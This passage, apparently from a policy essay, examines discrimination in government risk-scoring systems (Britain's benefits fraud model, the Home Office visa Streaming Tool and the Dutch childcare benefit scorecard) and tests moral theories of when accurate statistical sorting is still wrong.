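Equal hit rates are weaker evidence of fair treatment than they seem, because the department's measure counts every refusal as a correct flag, even when the caseworker refused an honest request by mistake. Such mistakes may be more common for non-UK nationals, since caseworkers review all the relevant information, presumably including nationality, and foreign documents may be harder to obtain or check. Suppose only 25% of the flagged requests from non-UK nationals were fraudulent, but caseworkers also refused one in 18 of the honest ones. The measured hit rate would be 29%, close to the 30% assumed for UK nationals. Withholding the score from caseworkers stops them from deferring to the model, but their mistaken refusals would still count as correct flags.

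Two groups can also have the same hit rate even though the model flags some members of one group on weaker grounds. If the model flags 100 British requests with a 20% risk of fraud and 100 with a 40% risk, its hit rate is 30%. It is also 30% if the model flags 100 foreign requests with a 10% risk and 100 with a 50% risk. The model would then have flagged some foreign claimants at a 10% risk, but no British claimants below 20%. An auditor could look for this by comparing only requests that scored just above the threshold.

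Above all, a hit rate covers only the requests that the model flagged, so it can't show how common fraud is among all requests. In the next table, 10% of unflagged requests from each group are fraudulent. The figures are invented, but they fit the published ratios for nationality and, for UK nationals, the finding that fraud is 2.9 times as common in flagged requests as in a random sample.

| | UK nationals | Non-UK nationals |
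|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 200 | 454 |
| Fraudulent, among flagged requests | 60 | 132 |
| Fraudulent, among unflagged requests | 980 | 955 |
| All fraudulent requests | 1,040 | 1,087 |

In this case, fraud is less than 5% more common among requests from non-UK nationals, yet the model flags them 2.27 times as often, and the hit rates are still almost equal. If fraud were more than twice as common among unflagged requests from non-UK nationals as among those from UK nationals, the higher selection rate would match a real difference in fraud. The published ratios are compatible with either case.

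The control sample could settle this, because caseworkers check some low-risk requests too. The department would have to break the results down by nationality and might need a larger sample to do so reliably. Its assessment contains no such breakdown, and Schofield told MPs that the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure the exact share of fraudulent requests. Without either, the department can't support its view that a "good" outcome means flagging a group in proportion to the fraud in it.

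### An assurance about nationality

In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA) reported on whether the model discriminates by nationality. The IMA is a watchdog for the rights that citizens of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein kept in Britain after Brexit. Its report, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), says that the IMA saw classified data from the department, which assured it that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model". The IMA concluded that the people it protects are at no increased risk of disadvantage from the model, and closed the matter.

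If the assurance is correct, it rules out one explanation for the disparity, but it doesn't support the conclusion. The model doesn't use nationality and still flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, so other inputs must differ between the two groups. A short record of work or residence in Britain would be an obvious candidate, though the department has not disclosed the inputs. The IMA could still be right about EU citizens. The department's figure covers all foreigners, and the model might flag Poles no more often than Britons but people from outside Europe much more often. The IMA's public summary gives no rates that would show whether it does.

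The department says that nationality is not a protected characteristic, although the Equality Act 2010 includes it in the definition of race.

It also withheld information from 17 fields of its transparency record, by Trendall's count, because it believes the details could help fraudsters. That is a good reason to hide the inputs and the threshold, but a much weaker one to hide hit rates by nationality or age, which would hardly help anyone get a false request past the model.

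Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, wants the government to stop using any tool that has unexplained bias. Whether this would help the groups that the model flags most depends on what replaces the model. Under the assumed rates, random checks that found as much fraud as the model would affect at least 52 honest claimants per 1,000 requests in every group, compared with the model's 32 for non-UK nationals and 46 for people aged 55 to 65. The department could instead stop using the model without replacing it and accept the extra fraud. By its own count, this would cost less than £2 million a year, though the cost could be higher if the model also deters people from attempting fraud.

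### The promised retraining

In July 2025 the department promised to retrain the model and to measure whether retraining reduced the disparities by age and nationality. Trendall reported in April 2026 that the details would come in an "effectiveness assessment" later that year. The department's permanent secretary wrote to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee about that assessment on 10 July, and the committee published the letter on 3 September as *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). The IMA's decision in August still referred to the fairness assessment of July 2025.

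Retraining could improve every measure for older people. If the model stopped flagging the requests that caseworkers nearly always approve, fewer honest people would have to send in evidence and the hit rate would rise. The gap between nationalities is harder to fix. The department could bring the selection rates closer together by setting a higher threshold for non-UK nationals, but flags on them would then be right more often than flags on UK nationals, and it would have to use nationality openly. The department would avoid both problems if it could find inputs that better separate honest from fraudulent requests.

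MPs have asked for figures with little success. In July 2025 one asked whether the department collects data on false positives from "algorithmic fraud detection tools". The minister replied that the department does not use this term, and mentioned the fairness assessment it had just published (Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2025)). In October 2026 another asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and for the rates by protected characteristic. The answer was that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026)). This may be literally true, since the model sends requests to a caseworker for review, but the answer included none of the rates.

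The department is also testing AI for a much larger set of checks. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported a trial of a model that picks existing Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews, but staff still make all the decisions. Claimants under review may have to send in documents and attend an interview. One man told Big Brother Watch that the demands for evidence had put him under serious "psychological strain". Staff had reviewed 1.15 million claims by March 2025, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. By comparison, the advances model would affect about 20,000 people a year if it flagged 2% of a million requests.

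## Visa and childcare benefit checks: nationality as a sign of risk

Two public bodies used nationality as a sign that an application needed closer checking. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, rated some visa applications as high-risk because of the applicant's nationality, and the Dutch tax authority scored parents who claimed childcare benefit partly on whether they were Dutch. Britain's benefits department says its fraud model does not use nationality.

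### Red, amber and green visa applications

In 2015/16 the Home Office processed about 2.9 million applications for permission to enter the UK. From 2015 it used software called the Streaming Tool to rate applications green (low risk), amber (medium) or red (high). An official then decided each application, but the colour affected how long they could spend on it. Bolt (2017), the government's immigration inspector, found in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* that managers in Croydon expected an official to decide 75 green, 35 amber or 25 red visit applications a day. For amber and red applications, officials might verify documents, telephone an employer or interview a British sponsor.

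The tool was apparently a set of rules written by people, not a classifier learned from data. Bolt describes yes/no questions, which staff revised using intelligence and feedback from the officials who made the decisions. He calls this a "decision tree", a term that can also mean a tree learned from data, but nothing in his account suggests that software chose the questions. When someone temporarily deleted one question in Croydon, the tool rated some applications amber that it would normally have rated green. The tool still discriminated statistically, because the Home Office fed it data on how earlier visitors had broken the conditions of their visas.

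UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020) explains that the Home Office kept a list of "suspect" nationalities, and anyone who held one automatically got a red rating. An unlisted nationality, combined with other facts, could also contribute to an amber or red rating.

Bolt obtained the results for visit visas in Croydon in January and February 2017.

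| Rating | Applications | Granted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Amber | 3,662 | 81.1% | 18.9% |
| Red | 6,421 | 48.6% | 51.4% |

Figures like these could arise because the tool correctly identified weak applications or because it swayed the officials. Bolt warned of confirmation bias, meaning that officials might look for evidence that supported the colour and discount the rest. Managers had to review refusals of green applications and approvals of red ones, but not decisions that agreed with the rating. When inspectors disputed some decisions, managers appeared to cite the rating to defend them. But nearly half of the red applicants got their visas, so officials did not always follow the colour. Bolt wrote only that the tool risked becoming a decision-making tool, although lawyers later cited him as saying that it had become one.

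The Home Office could have separated the two explanations by giving some officials the same applications without the colours. The benefits department avoids the problem by hiding its model's scores from caseworkers.

### A challenge that never reached judgment

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, asked the High Court to review whether the tool was lawful. Foxglove, a group that campaigns and litigates over technology, supported the claim. According to *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (Monckton Chambers, 2020), by JCWI's own barristers, the charity argued that the tool directly discriminated by race, was irrational because refusals fed back into the list, and encouraged confirmation bias.

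On 3 August 2020 the government's lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool. It did so four days later, and no court ruled on the arguments.

The government conceded some of the facts, but not that the tool was discriminatory or irrational. It confirmed that nationality was "one of the relevant factors", and Relocate Magazine reports that its lawyers admitted there was a confidential list that led to automatic red ratings. It also agreed to consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality when it redesigned the process. "We do not accept the allegations", the Home Office said, according to EIN's *Home Office suspends use of digital streaming tool for visa applications*. JCWI's legal policy director replied that the withdrawal "effectively concedes the claim". That goes too far, because a government may drop a system to avoid the cost or embarrassment of defending it,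 even if it expects to win.

The Home Office said that until a new system was ready, it would sort applications by information about the person, such as previous travel, and leave out nationality (BBC's *Home Office drops 'racist' algorithm from visa decisions*). It planned to finish the redesign by 30 October 2020, Statewatch reports. But when inspectors returned in 2022, the system they examined was still an "interim workflow routing solution", according to EIN.

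### Nationality in British equality law

Section 4 of the Equality Act 2010 lists nine protected characteristics. The list includes race but not nationality, but section 9 defines race to include colour, nationality, and ethnic or national origins. Treating someone worse because they are Romanian is therefore race discrimination under the Act, and the benefits department's statement that nationality is not a protected characteristic is right only about the wording of the list.

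Section 29 applies this to public bodies, which cannot justify direct race discrimination by showing that their statistics are accurate. Because the purpose of immigration control is to treat foreigners differently from citizens, it would be nearly impossible without an exception. Schedule 3 allows a minister acting personally, or an official acting under a minister's authorisation or under immigration legislation, to discriminate by nationality or by ethnic or national origins when carrying out immigration functions. A minister could therefore authorise a list of nationalities, but the exception does not cover colour.

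The Home Office relied on such an authorisation. According to UK Human Rights Blog, it permitted only a "more rigorous examination" of certain applications. Much of the dispute therefore depended on how the colour ratings affected officials' decisions. If a red rating only led officials to check more, the authorisation arguably covered it, but making them more likely to refuse an applicant on the same evidence would have gone further than the minister had allowed. The exception was no defence to the irrationality argument, which did not depend on the Equality Act.

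Fraud checks on benefits are not an immigration function, so the exception in Schedule 3 does not cover them. Schedule 23 has another exception, for some unequal treatment by nationality that legislation requires or a minister has approved. The benefits department says its model leaves out nationality. If so, the department would not need this exception to defend against a claim of direct discrimination. The model could still discriminate indirectly, because the law treats nationality as part of race.

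### How a list of suspect nationalities can confirm itself

The Home Office could put a nationality on its list if officials associated it with many "adverse events", such as visitors overstaying or working illegally. According to UK Human Rights Blog, refused applications also counted as adverse events. This could create a feedback loop even if the software didn't learn, as long as someone updated the list using past refusals.

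Suppose two nationalities each submit 1,000 applications, and 100 from each are bad, meaning the applicant would break the rules. Only one nationality is on the list. Officials examine its applications closely and refuse 90% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. They check the other nationality's applications lightly and refuse 40% of the bad ones and 1% of the good ones.

| | Listed nationality | Unlisted nationality |
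|---|---|---|
| Bad applications | 100 | 100 |
| Bad applications refused | 90 | 40 |
| Good applications refused | 45 | 9 |
| All refusals | 135 (13.5%) | 49 (4.9%) |
| Bad applications granted | 10 | 60 |

Applicants of both nationalities are equally honest, but the listed nationality's refusal rate is almost three times as high, which appears to confirm that it belongs on the list. Good applicants from the listed country are five times as likely to be turned away.

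Counting only people who break the rules after arrival would give the opposite impression, with 10 from the listed nationality and 60 from the unlisted one. If the Home Office counted both refusals and breaches, and discovered every breach, the totals would be 145 and 109. The difference of 36 comes entirely from the additional good applications that officials refused. The Home Office records every refusal but does not discover every breach, so the gap would be wider in practice. If it discovered half the breaches, the totals would be 140 and 79.

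A rule for updating the list shows how long such a mistake can last. Suppose the Home Office lists every nationality with a refusal rate above 10%. If b is the share of bad applications, the refusal rates are:

close scrutiny: 0.90 × b + 0.05 × (1 − b)

light scrutiny: 0.40 × b + 0.01 × (1 − b)

A listed nationality leaves the list only if b falls below about 6%, and an unlisted one joins it only if b rises above 23%. A country with 7% bad applications could therefore remain on the list indefinitely while a country with 20% stayed off it.

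In this example, closer scrutiny stops 50 more bad applications from the listed nationality. But it would stop just as many from the unlisted one, so this is no reason to single out the listed nationality. Officials could discover the mistake by checking a random sample of applications from each nationality equally closely, since both would then have a refusal rate of 13.5%.

The claimants argued soundly that the Home Office's rules allowed such a loop. The public record doesn't show how much the loop contributed to the actual list, because it contains no refusal rates by nationality for applications that received equal scrutiny. Some listed nationalities may well have had more bad applications.

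### Beliefs that make themselves true

The belief about the listed nationality is false throughout, whereas in Arrow's theory of discrimination a belief becomes true because it changes how people behave. Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury developed Arrow's idea in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993). In their model, workers decide whether to train for a job, and employers see only the result of an imperfect test of whether workers trained.

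In an invented version, the test has three possible results.

| Test result | Trained workers | Untrained workers |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pass | 40% | 10% |
| Unclear | 55% | 25% |
| Fail | 5% | 65% |

The employer loses as much from a bad hire as it gains from a good one, so it hires people with a given result only if more than half of them have trained. It believes that 60% of group A and 30% of group B have trained. If so, 77% of the people in group A with an unclear result have trained, but only 49% of those in group B. It therefore hires people in group A who have a clear pass or an unclear result, but hires people in group B only if they have a clear pass.

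Training raises the chance of being hired from 35% to 95% in group A, but only from 10% to 40% in group B. Suppose the job is worth €10,000 to a worker, and workers' training costs are spread evenly between €0 and €10,000. Training is then worth €6,000 to people in group A and €3,000 to people in group B, so 60% of group A and 30% of group B choose to train. The employer was right about both groups, even though the groups began with the same abilities and training costs.

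Random testing would expose the mistake about visas, but it would confirm the employer's belief that few people in group B train. To discover that the employer's standard keeps them from training, someone would have to change the standard and wait for workers to respond. Coate and Loury showed that a hiring quota may not correct this. If employers meet the quota by accepting untrained people from group B, members of the group have less to gain from training, and employers may go on believing that few of them train.

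Visa applicants can also change their behaviour because of how they expect to be treated. Foxglove said that universities and charities had told it they no longer tried to bring colleagues from certain countries to Britain. This evidence is anecdotal, but the effect could be large. If half of the good applicants in the visa example stopped applying and all the bad ones still applied, the share of bad applications would rise from 10% to 18%, and the list would become more accurate because it had deterred honest people.

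### The Dutch childcare benefit model

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit. The tax authority pays it in advance and calculates the final amount later, which makes mistakes and fraud easy. From 2013 the authority used a classifier, the "risk classification model", to pick out applications likely to be incorrect. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes the system.

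The model learned from past applications labelled correct or incorrect. Training produced a scorecard with points for dozens of characteristics, including whether the applicant was Dutch. The model counted people with dual nationality as Dutch and did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. The director of the benefits office said that not being Dutch raised the estimated risk but was never enough on its own for a high score.

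Each month officials checked the 100 highest-scoring applications. They could not see which characteristics had caused a score. The check could delay payment, and officials usually asked the parent for documents. If they approved the application, the parent received the money with any arrears.

In October 2018 the tax authority removed nationality as an input, because it found in training that nationality no longer helped to predict incorrect applications. It said that better public information and an improved application form had reduced the number of errors. Applications were labelled "incorrect" whether the cause was a mistake or dishonesty, so if that explanation is right, nationality may have been predicting trouble with Dutch forms more than dishonesty.

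The tax authority could thus argue that nationality had been a useful predictor for years. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens still found that using it was discriminatory, because the unequal treatment was disproportionate to the aim. It also found the use unlawful, because a less intrusive method was possible. A foreign parent's entitlement depended on lawful residence, but the scorecards had no input for that.

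The data protection authority also objected to two practices that did not involve the model. The tax authority had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which it did not need, and had used nationality to search for organised fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes one such search, in which officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality after a warning about 120 to 150 Ghanaians. At least 97% of those applicants were under suspicion only because of their nationality.

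In 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that it did not select people for checks by nationality. Two years later the director of the benefits office admitted that its earlier answers had been wrong or incomplete. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million, Computable reports, and the responsible minister accepted the findings (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021).

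### What the model did and what the recovery rules did

If a parent had forgotten to sign the childcare contract or had paid part of their own contribution late, the tax authority could reclaim everything it had paid. These recovery rules, much more than a delayed payment or a request for documents, explain why the affair ruined families and brought down the Dutch government in January 2021.

Suppose two families each spend €15,000 on childcare and forget to sign the contract. The state refunds 96% of the cost to low-income families and a third to high-income families, so the poorer family must repay €14,400 and the richer one €5,000 for the same mistake. If officials also labelled a parent a fraudster, they automatically treated a debt above €3,000 as the result of intent or gross negligence, and the parent lost the right to repay in instalments. Amnesty International describes parents who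 fell into debt, lost their jobs, were evicted or divorced. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

A family's expected loss depended on its chance of selection, the chance that officials would then find a fault, and the amount they would reclaim. The nationality input raised the chance of selection for foreign parents, while the recovery rules set the amount. The same model would have caused these parents delays and paperwork if the rules had been milder, much as the British model for benefit advances does. The rules would still have ruined families over small mistakes without the model, but some of the families affected would have been different.

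The model also cannot have selected most of the victims if it picked about 100 applications a month. It would have picked no more than about 7,000 applications between 2013 and October 2018, but 42,000 parents had come forward as victims by mid-2021. Many came under suspicion in other ways, for example through investigations of childcare agencies.

According to Equinet, the odds that the model would select a person of foreign descent in 2014 were 8.4 times the odds for others. The ratio was 16.1 for investigations outside the model by CAF, a team that looked for organised fraud. These ratios do not measure the effect of the nationality input, because many people of foreign descent were Dutch citizens and the model counted them as Dutch.

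### Nationality as a condition and as a clue

Amnesty International accepts that states may sometimes distinguish between citizens and foreigners. For example, they may reserve welfare for people with close enough ties to the country, and consider nationality when they assess whether someone qualifies on that basis. Amnesty objects to treating nationality as a sign that someone who does qualify might cheat. Childcare benefit was open to every lawful resident who worked or studied and used registered childcare, so the risk model used nationality only as a sign of possible cheating.

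The distinction is less clear for visas. Indian citizens need a visa to visit Britain for a week, while Canadians do not, and governments set such requirements partly because of how earlier visitors behaved. A defender of the Streaming Tool could argue that if a state may require visas from everyone of a certain nationality, it may also check some of their applications more closely. Bolt, too, thought it sensible to sort applications when there were so many. But a visa requirement is public and leaves officials free to judge each applicant on the evidence. A secret list can change how they read that evidence, and the applicant has no way to object.

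Nationality can also be a proxy for ethnic origin. Amnesty concluded that the Dutch model amounted to racial profiling. The government answered that the model processed no data on race or ethnicity, which was true but does not rule out the use of a proxy. It also argued that considering whether someone was Dutch did not make nationality a risk factor, which is hard to take seriously. Tax authority staff could confuse nationality with ethnicity. One employee's email mentioned an overview of applications by "ethnicity", and the authority later said the writer had meant nationality.

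The proxy was crude, though, because the model put Belgians and Ghanaians in the same category and counted a Dutch citizen of Moroccan descent as Dutch. Officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest", but most people from the Dutch Caribbean are Dutch citizens, so the nationality input could not single them out. Amnesty infers from the nationality input and the searches by nationality that racial prejudice motivated the authority. The input alone is weak evidence of this, because a learned model keeps any input that helps predict the label, even if a person first chose to include it. The remark about Antilleans and the search through all Ghanaian applicants are better evidence.

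### Redress in 2026

The Dutch government promised at least €30,000 to every parent whom the tax authority had wrongly accused. By mid-2026 it had finished nearly all the full assessments of parents' cases, according to a progress letter to parliament (1848.nl, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)*, 2026). Many parents are still waiting for compensation for further losses. The government wants to make everyone entitled to this compensation an offer by the end of 2027, but one of the foundations handling these claims settles about 300 a month and would need to settle at least 675 (Hart van Nederland, *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, 2026).

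Children were harmed too, and some were taken from their parents. In September 2026 families learned that a promised review of all the cases in which authorities had taken children into care would not go ahead for now (EenVandaag, *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire*, 2026). On 25 November a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for the harm to one victim's children. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026), members of parliament van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti questioned the government about the ruling.

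The state has probably also compensated many people it did not wrong. NL Times's *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated* (2026) reports on an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources put the number at 20,000 or more. The number of parents compensated is therefore a poor measure of how many the tax authority harmed, and an even worse one of how many of them the model had selected. In 2021, Amnesty complained that the fixed payment offered no separate redress for discrimination. A Dutch parent whom officials found through a childcare agency could receive the same €30,000 as a foreign parent whom the model had selected partly for being foreign.

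## When accurate sorting is still wrong: moral accounts tested on the cases

Anyone who agrees with the Dutch regulator that scoring parents by nationality was discriminatory, even if it helped to predict incorrect applications, needs an objection other than inaccuracy. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several, which lead to different verdicts. By some of these, the Dutch scorecard was clearly wrong, but the man whom Svea refused credit has little to complain about.

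### Accuracy as the only test

The simplest view is that accurate sorting wrongs nobody. A lender may reasonably want to know who will repay. If it treats people with equal risks alike, they can complain only if it has misjudged their risk.

Much public criticism of software assumes that the wrong lies in mistaken inferences. Barocas, in *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination* (2014), examines complaints by regulators, journalists and campaigners. One came from David Vladeck, a former head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, who imagined a health insurer inferring that someone has an unhealthy diet because they spent hours reading about deep fat fryers, when they were only shopping for a present. If mistakes were the only problem, the insurer would have done nothing wrong had the shopper really eaten badly. Barocas thinks such complaints are common partly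 because a faulty inference is much easier to object to than a correct one.

On this view, the surcharge for drivers born in Laos is wrong, and so is a visa list that confirms itself. The view can also apply to a model with high overall accuracy. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) quotes a warning by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt that patterns that hold for the majority may not hold for a minority. For example, a model that is correct for 90% of 950 citizens but only 50% of 50 foreigners is correct for 88% of people overall.

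But "accurate" can only mean accurate about groups. In the earlier credit example, the lender correctly estimated that the men it refused had a 9% risk of default, yet 91 of every 100 of them would have repaid.

More accurate prediction can also make things worse. Barocas quotes the conference organiser Alistair Croll, who worried that better prediction would make people less willing to share risks. Suppose 10 of 100 households will each suffer €10,000 of damage next year. If nobody can tell which, each household pays €1,000 and all are covered. With a perfect forecast, the accurate price is €10,000 for ten households and nothing for the rest, so insurance no longer protects those ten from the loss. A defender of accuracy can reply that the insurer has treated nobody unfairly, and that a society which wants to share bad luck can do so through taxes. This reply is coherent, but it concedes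 that accurate prices don't determine what people owe one another.

### Judging people as individuals

The Finnish tribunal objected that Svea had judged a man by how other people behaved. The general argument is that everyone has a claim to be judged on their own merits. Group statistics are facts about others, so a decision that relies on them wrongs the person even if the statistics are accurate.

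*Fairness in Machine Learning* describes a reply by the legal scholar Frederick Schauer. Suppose an employer turns away smokers because they are less productive on average, then replaces this rule with an aptitude test. The employer is still generalising, now from test scores to job performance. Unless the test is perfect, some people who fail it would have done the job well.

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen is among those who reject the view that discrimination is wrong because it fails to treat people as individuals. One criticism of that view is that it covers too much. The employer generalises about smokers just as it might about women, but few people consider the two equally objectionable. Taken literally, the view would also rule out every classifier.

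Eidelson (2020), in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, defends a narrower version. He separates two meanings of treating someone as an individual. One is deciding case by case, as the football manager Harry Redknapp reportedly did with his players' training. This often gives better results, but there is nothing especially moral about it. A town does the same for dogs when it tests each one for safety instead of banning certain breeds.

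The other meaning is respect for a person who has partly shaped their own life through choices. Eidelson thinks this requires a decision-maker to give reasonable weight to evidence of those choices if it is relevant and reasonably available. His example is an employer who rejects a job applicant for a criminal record despite obvious evidence of rehabilitation. In his view, the employer may use statistics, even about race, as long as it still gives such evidence reasonable weight.

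This version would permit Phelps's formula, because an employer who gives a test score the weight its reliability warrants, and relies on the group average for the rest, has not ignored anything about the applicant. Svea overlooked the man's lack of payment defaults and could have asked about his income, but decided based on his sex and mother tongue. A 19-year-old driver has a weaker complaint, because the insurer has hardly any driving record to overlook. The Austrian model falls in between, because it used four years of each person's work history alongside age and sex, but treated a father raising his children alone like any other man.

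Eidelson adds that respect can require attention to a person's group. If prejudice has lowered some applicants' marks, a university can read the marks correctly only if it knows whom the prejudice affected. Likewise, a good appraisal from a manager who underrates women is stronger evidence of a woman's ability than of a man's, and a hiring model that isn't given applicants' sex cannot make that correction.

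The weak point in Eidelson's requirement is the word "reasonably". Better information costs money and may invade people's privacy, so how much of it a decision-maker must look for depends on what is at stake. Interviewing every claimant may be too much to ask before paying a £600 advance, but not before the state reclaims €15,000. The requirement also does not explain what is wrong with a surcharge for birthplace if the insurer also considers the driver's claims history.

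### Sorting that demeans

Hellman, in *When is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), argues that distinguishing between people by a trait is wrong when it demeans any of them. To demean someone is to treat them, from a position of power, as less worthy of respect than others. Whether an action demeans someone depends on what it means in its society, so the person who does it need not be prejudiced or mistaken.

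Her examples include a state that refuses driving licences to people under 16 and a company that avoids hiring women between 20 and 40. The generalisations behind both rules could be true. But nobody thinks the driving age marks children as lesser people, while the company's rule expresses the old idea that women belong at home.

This account suits software better than theories that trace the wrong to the decision-maker's contempt. *Fairness in Machine Learning* notes that a program cannot feel contempt. Its developers might, but a decision can be insulting even if nobody meant it to be.

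The search through all Dutch childcare benefit applicants with Ghanaian nationality was demeaning by this standard, since the state treated thousands of people as suspects because of where they came from. The Italian surcharge is arguably demeaning too, because it shows drivers who have lived in Italy since infancy that the insurer still counts their foreign birthplace against them. Higher premiums for young men are annoying, but hardly anyone takes them to mean that young men matter less.

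In Austria, the deduction for women looked like a judgment on them but often brought them more support. The rule on care duties is harder to defend, because counting these duties only for women treats children as their mothers' responsibility. If the wrong lies in the message a rule sends, the employment service could have wronged some women while helping them, just as charity can insult the people it helps.

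Secrecy is a more serious difficulty. *Algorithmic Decision-making, Discrimination and Disrespect* (Sahlgren 2020) applies a related theory of Eidelson's to software and concludes that some discrimination may be morally neutral if it stays secret. The Home Office kept its list of nationalities confidential, and a woman does not know which adverts Facebook withholds from her. It would be strange if hiding the list had made using it less wrong. Sahlgren answers that people are entitled to transparency for other reasons, such as accountability and trust. They are, but the woman has also lost a chance to apply, and that loss must count for something even if she never finds out.

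### Compounding an earlier injustice

Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, proposes a further reason against some accurate sorting, which is that it can compound an earlier injustice. Amy, an invented customer, is a victim of domestic abuse, which raises her risk of dying in the coming year. A life insurer that prices accurately therefore charges her more because of abuse it had no part in.

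In Hellman's sense, an actor compounds an injustice if it takes the injustice or its direct effects as its reason for acting and its action makes the victim's loss worse. An employer who rejects someone for poor skills can therefore compound the injustice of an underfunded school, even without knowing anything about that school.

Hellman treats this as a reason against the action, but one that other reasons may outweigh. She thinks the insurer should charge Amy an average rate. But an insurer that did this alone might lose customers to its competitors, so a law may have to require it of all insurers. In hiring and lending, the reason may change the decision only for applicants who are just below the required standard.

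She also distinguishes data that injustice has made false from accurate data about unfair conditions. If managers underrate women, the records of women's performance are false. Records of women's pay can be accurate even if discrimination has kept that pay low. Better data collection can remove only the false records. A lender that replaces income with credit history, health or education may not avoid the problem, since discrimination can affect these too.

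The Austrian plan for the low group fits this account. Employers who avoid older or foreign applicants lower those applicants' chances of finding work, and the service would have used those low chances as a reason to withhold some programmes. A lower score that brought a young woman more help did not compound any injustice. The man in Finland has no complaint of this kind, and neither do young men who pay high premiums, unless some injustice to men explains their accidents.

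In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) doubts that compounding is a separate wrong. He imagines a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa who has suffered little racial injustice. She misses out on an opportunity in the United States because of a generalisation about Black candidates' qualifications, which is true only because of injustice to other people. The decision does not compound any earlier wrong against her, but it seems objectionable in the same way as decisions that do compound one. He thinks Amy's case troubles us for other reasons. The insurer burdens someone already badly off, and its price suggests that it is comfortable with what happened to her.

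Another example supports him. Two Austrian men looking for work are both 55 and have the same back injury. One was hurt because his employer ignored safety rules, the other because he slipped at home. If the employment service denies both of them a course, it compounds an injustice only in the first case. Hellman leaves open whether people should also avoid compounding misfortune. If they need not, her view implies that the service has an extra reason to help the first man. But an adviser with one place left on the course should surely ask which man would benefit more from it.

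Hellman has replied that inequality between groups matters but does not fully explain people's unease. Her account captures the fact that the insurer uses the abuse as its reason, which a count of winners and losers leaves out. Examples cannot easily show whether this matters in its own right, because victims of injustice are usually also worse off.

### Would the prediction survive in a fairer world?

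Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) raise another objection to Hellman in *Evidence Without Injustice*. They compare software that sends police where crime has been common with software that sends them where evenly spaced cameras have recorded a crime. Both may send more police to poor minority neighbourhoods, where innocent residents then face more stops and searches. Both therefore compound injustice, but the software that relies on past crime seems more unfair.

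They suggest asking whether the evidence would still predict the outcome in a similar world without the injustice. Camera footage would still show who was at the scene. Past crime in a neighbourhood would be a much weaker predictor if segregation and poverty had not concentrated crime there. The answer can also vary by place. Past thefts at a busy station would still predict future thefts, because crowds would attract pickpockets in a just society too.

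If evidence fails the test, Loi and colleagues advise more caution in using it to punish, but see an additional reason to use it to help. Their example is patients who are less likely to benefit from a drug because unstable housing makes it hard to store medicine or keep appointments. A hospital should offer these patients practical support rather than refuse them the drug.

This distinction is useful for the Austrian case. If older people's scores are low because employers prefer younger applicants, the low scores are a reason to give older people more help, which is the opposite of what the service planned. The test is less useful for insurance and credit, because a higher price or a refused loan is not clearly punishment or help. It also requires guessing what would happen without prejudice. Age might still predict unemployment if employers were not prejudiced, because health declines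 and some older people want to retire soon, but probably less strongly. Loi and colleagues accept that such judgments are uncertain and ask only for reasonable confidence.

### Counting the harm

In *Born Free and Equal?* (2014), Lippert-Rasmussen argues that when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong mainly because of its harmful effects. Many who hold such a view give extra weight to harms suffered by people who are already worse off, at least if they do not deserve to be.

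In an invented example, an insurer charges 10 foreign-born drivers €90 more each, which allows it to charge 90 others €10 less each. The total loss and the total gain are both €900. If the foreign-born drivers are poorer, so that each euro counts double for them, their loss counts as 1,800 against a gain of 900. The result is the same whether or not the surcharge matches their claims. The insurer could strengthen its case by showing a further benefit. For example, a price that rises with mileage might persuade people to drive less, but drivers can't change where they were born to avoid this surcharge.

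The scale of the harm explains why the Dutch case, in which parents faced ruinous debts, is so much worse than the British one, in which honest claimants typically waited an extra day. The account also explains why a low score may be harmless in a job centre that uses it to offer help.

*Differences That Make a Difference* reaches a similar view through a different argument. It describes discrimination as a social practice that imposes unreasonable burdens on people. It holds that statistical profiling is not wrong in itself, but that even statistically sound profiles may be objectionable. The difficulty is deciding when a burden is unreasonable, which depends partly on what everyone else gains.

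Many people are reluctant to rely on harm alone because whether a practice is wrong would then depend on how much others gain from it. If enough customers save a few euros each, their savings could outweigh a large loss to one person, even if benefits and losses to the worse off count for more. The authority could also justify insulting people if the insult did little damage, though Lippert-Rasmussen's supporters can count humiliation as harm.

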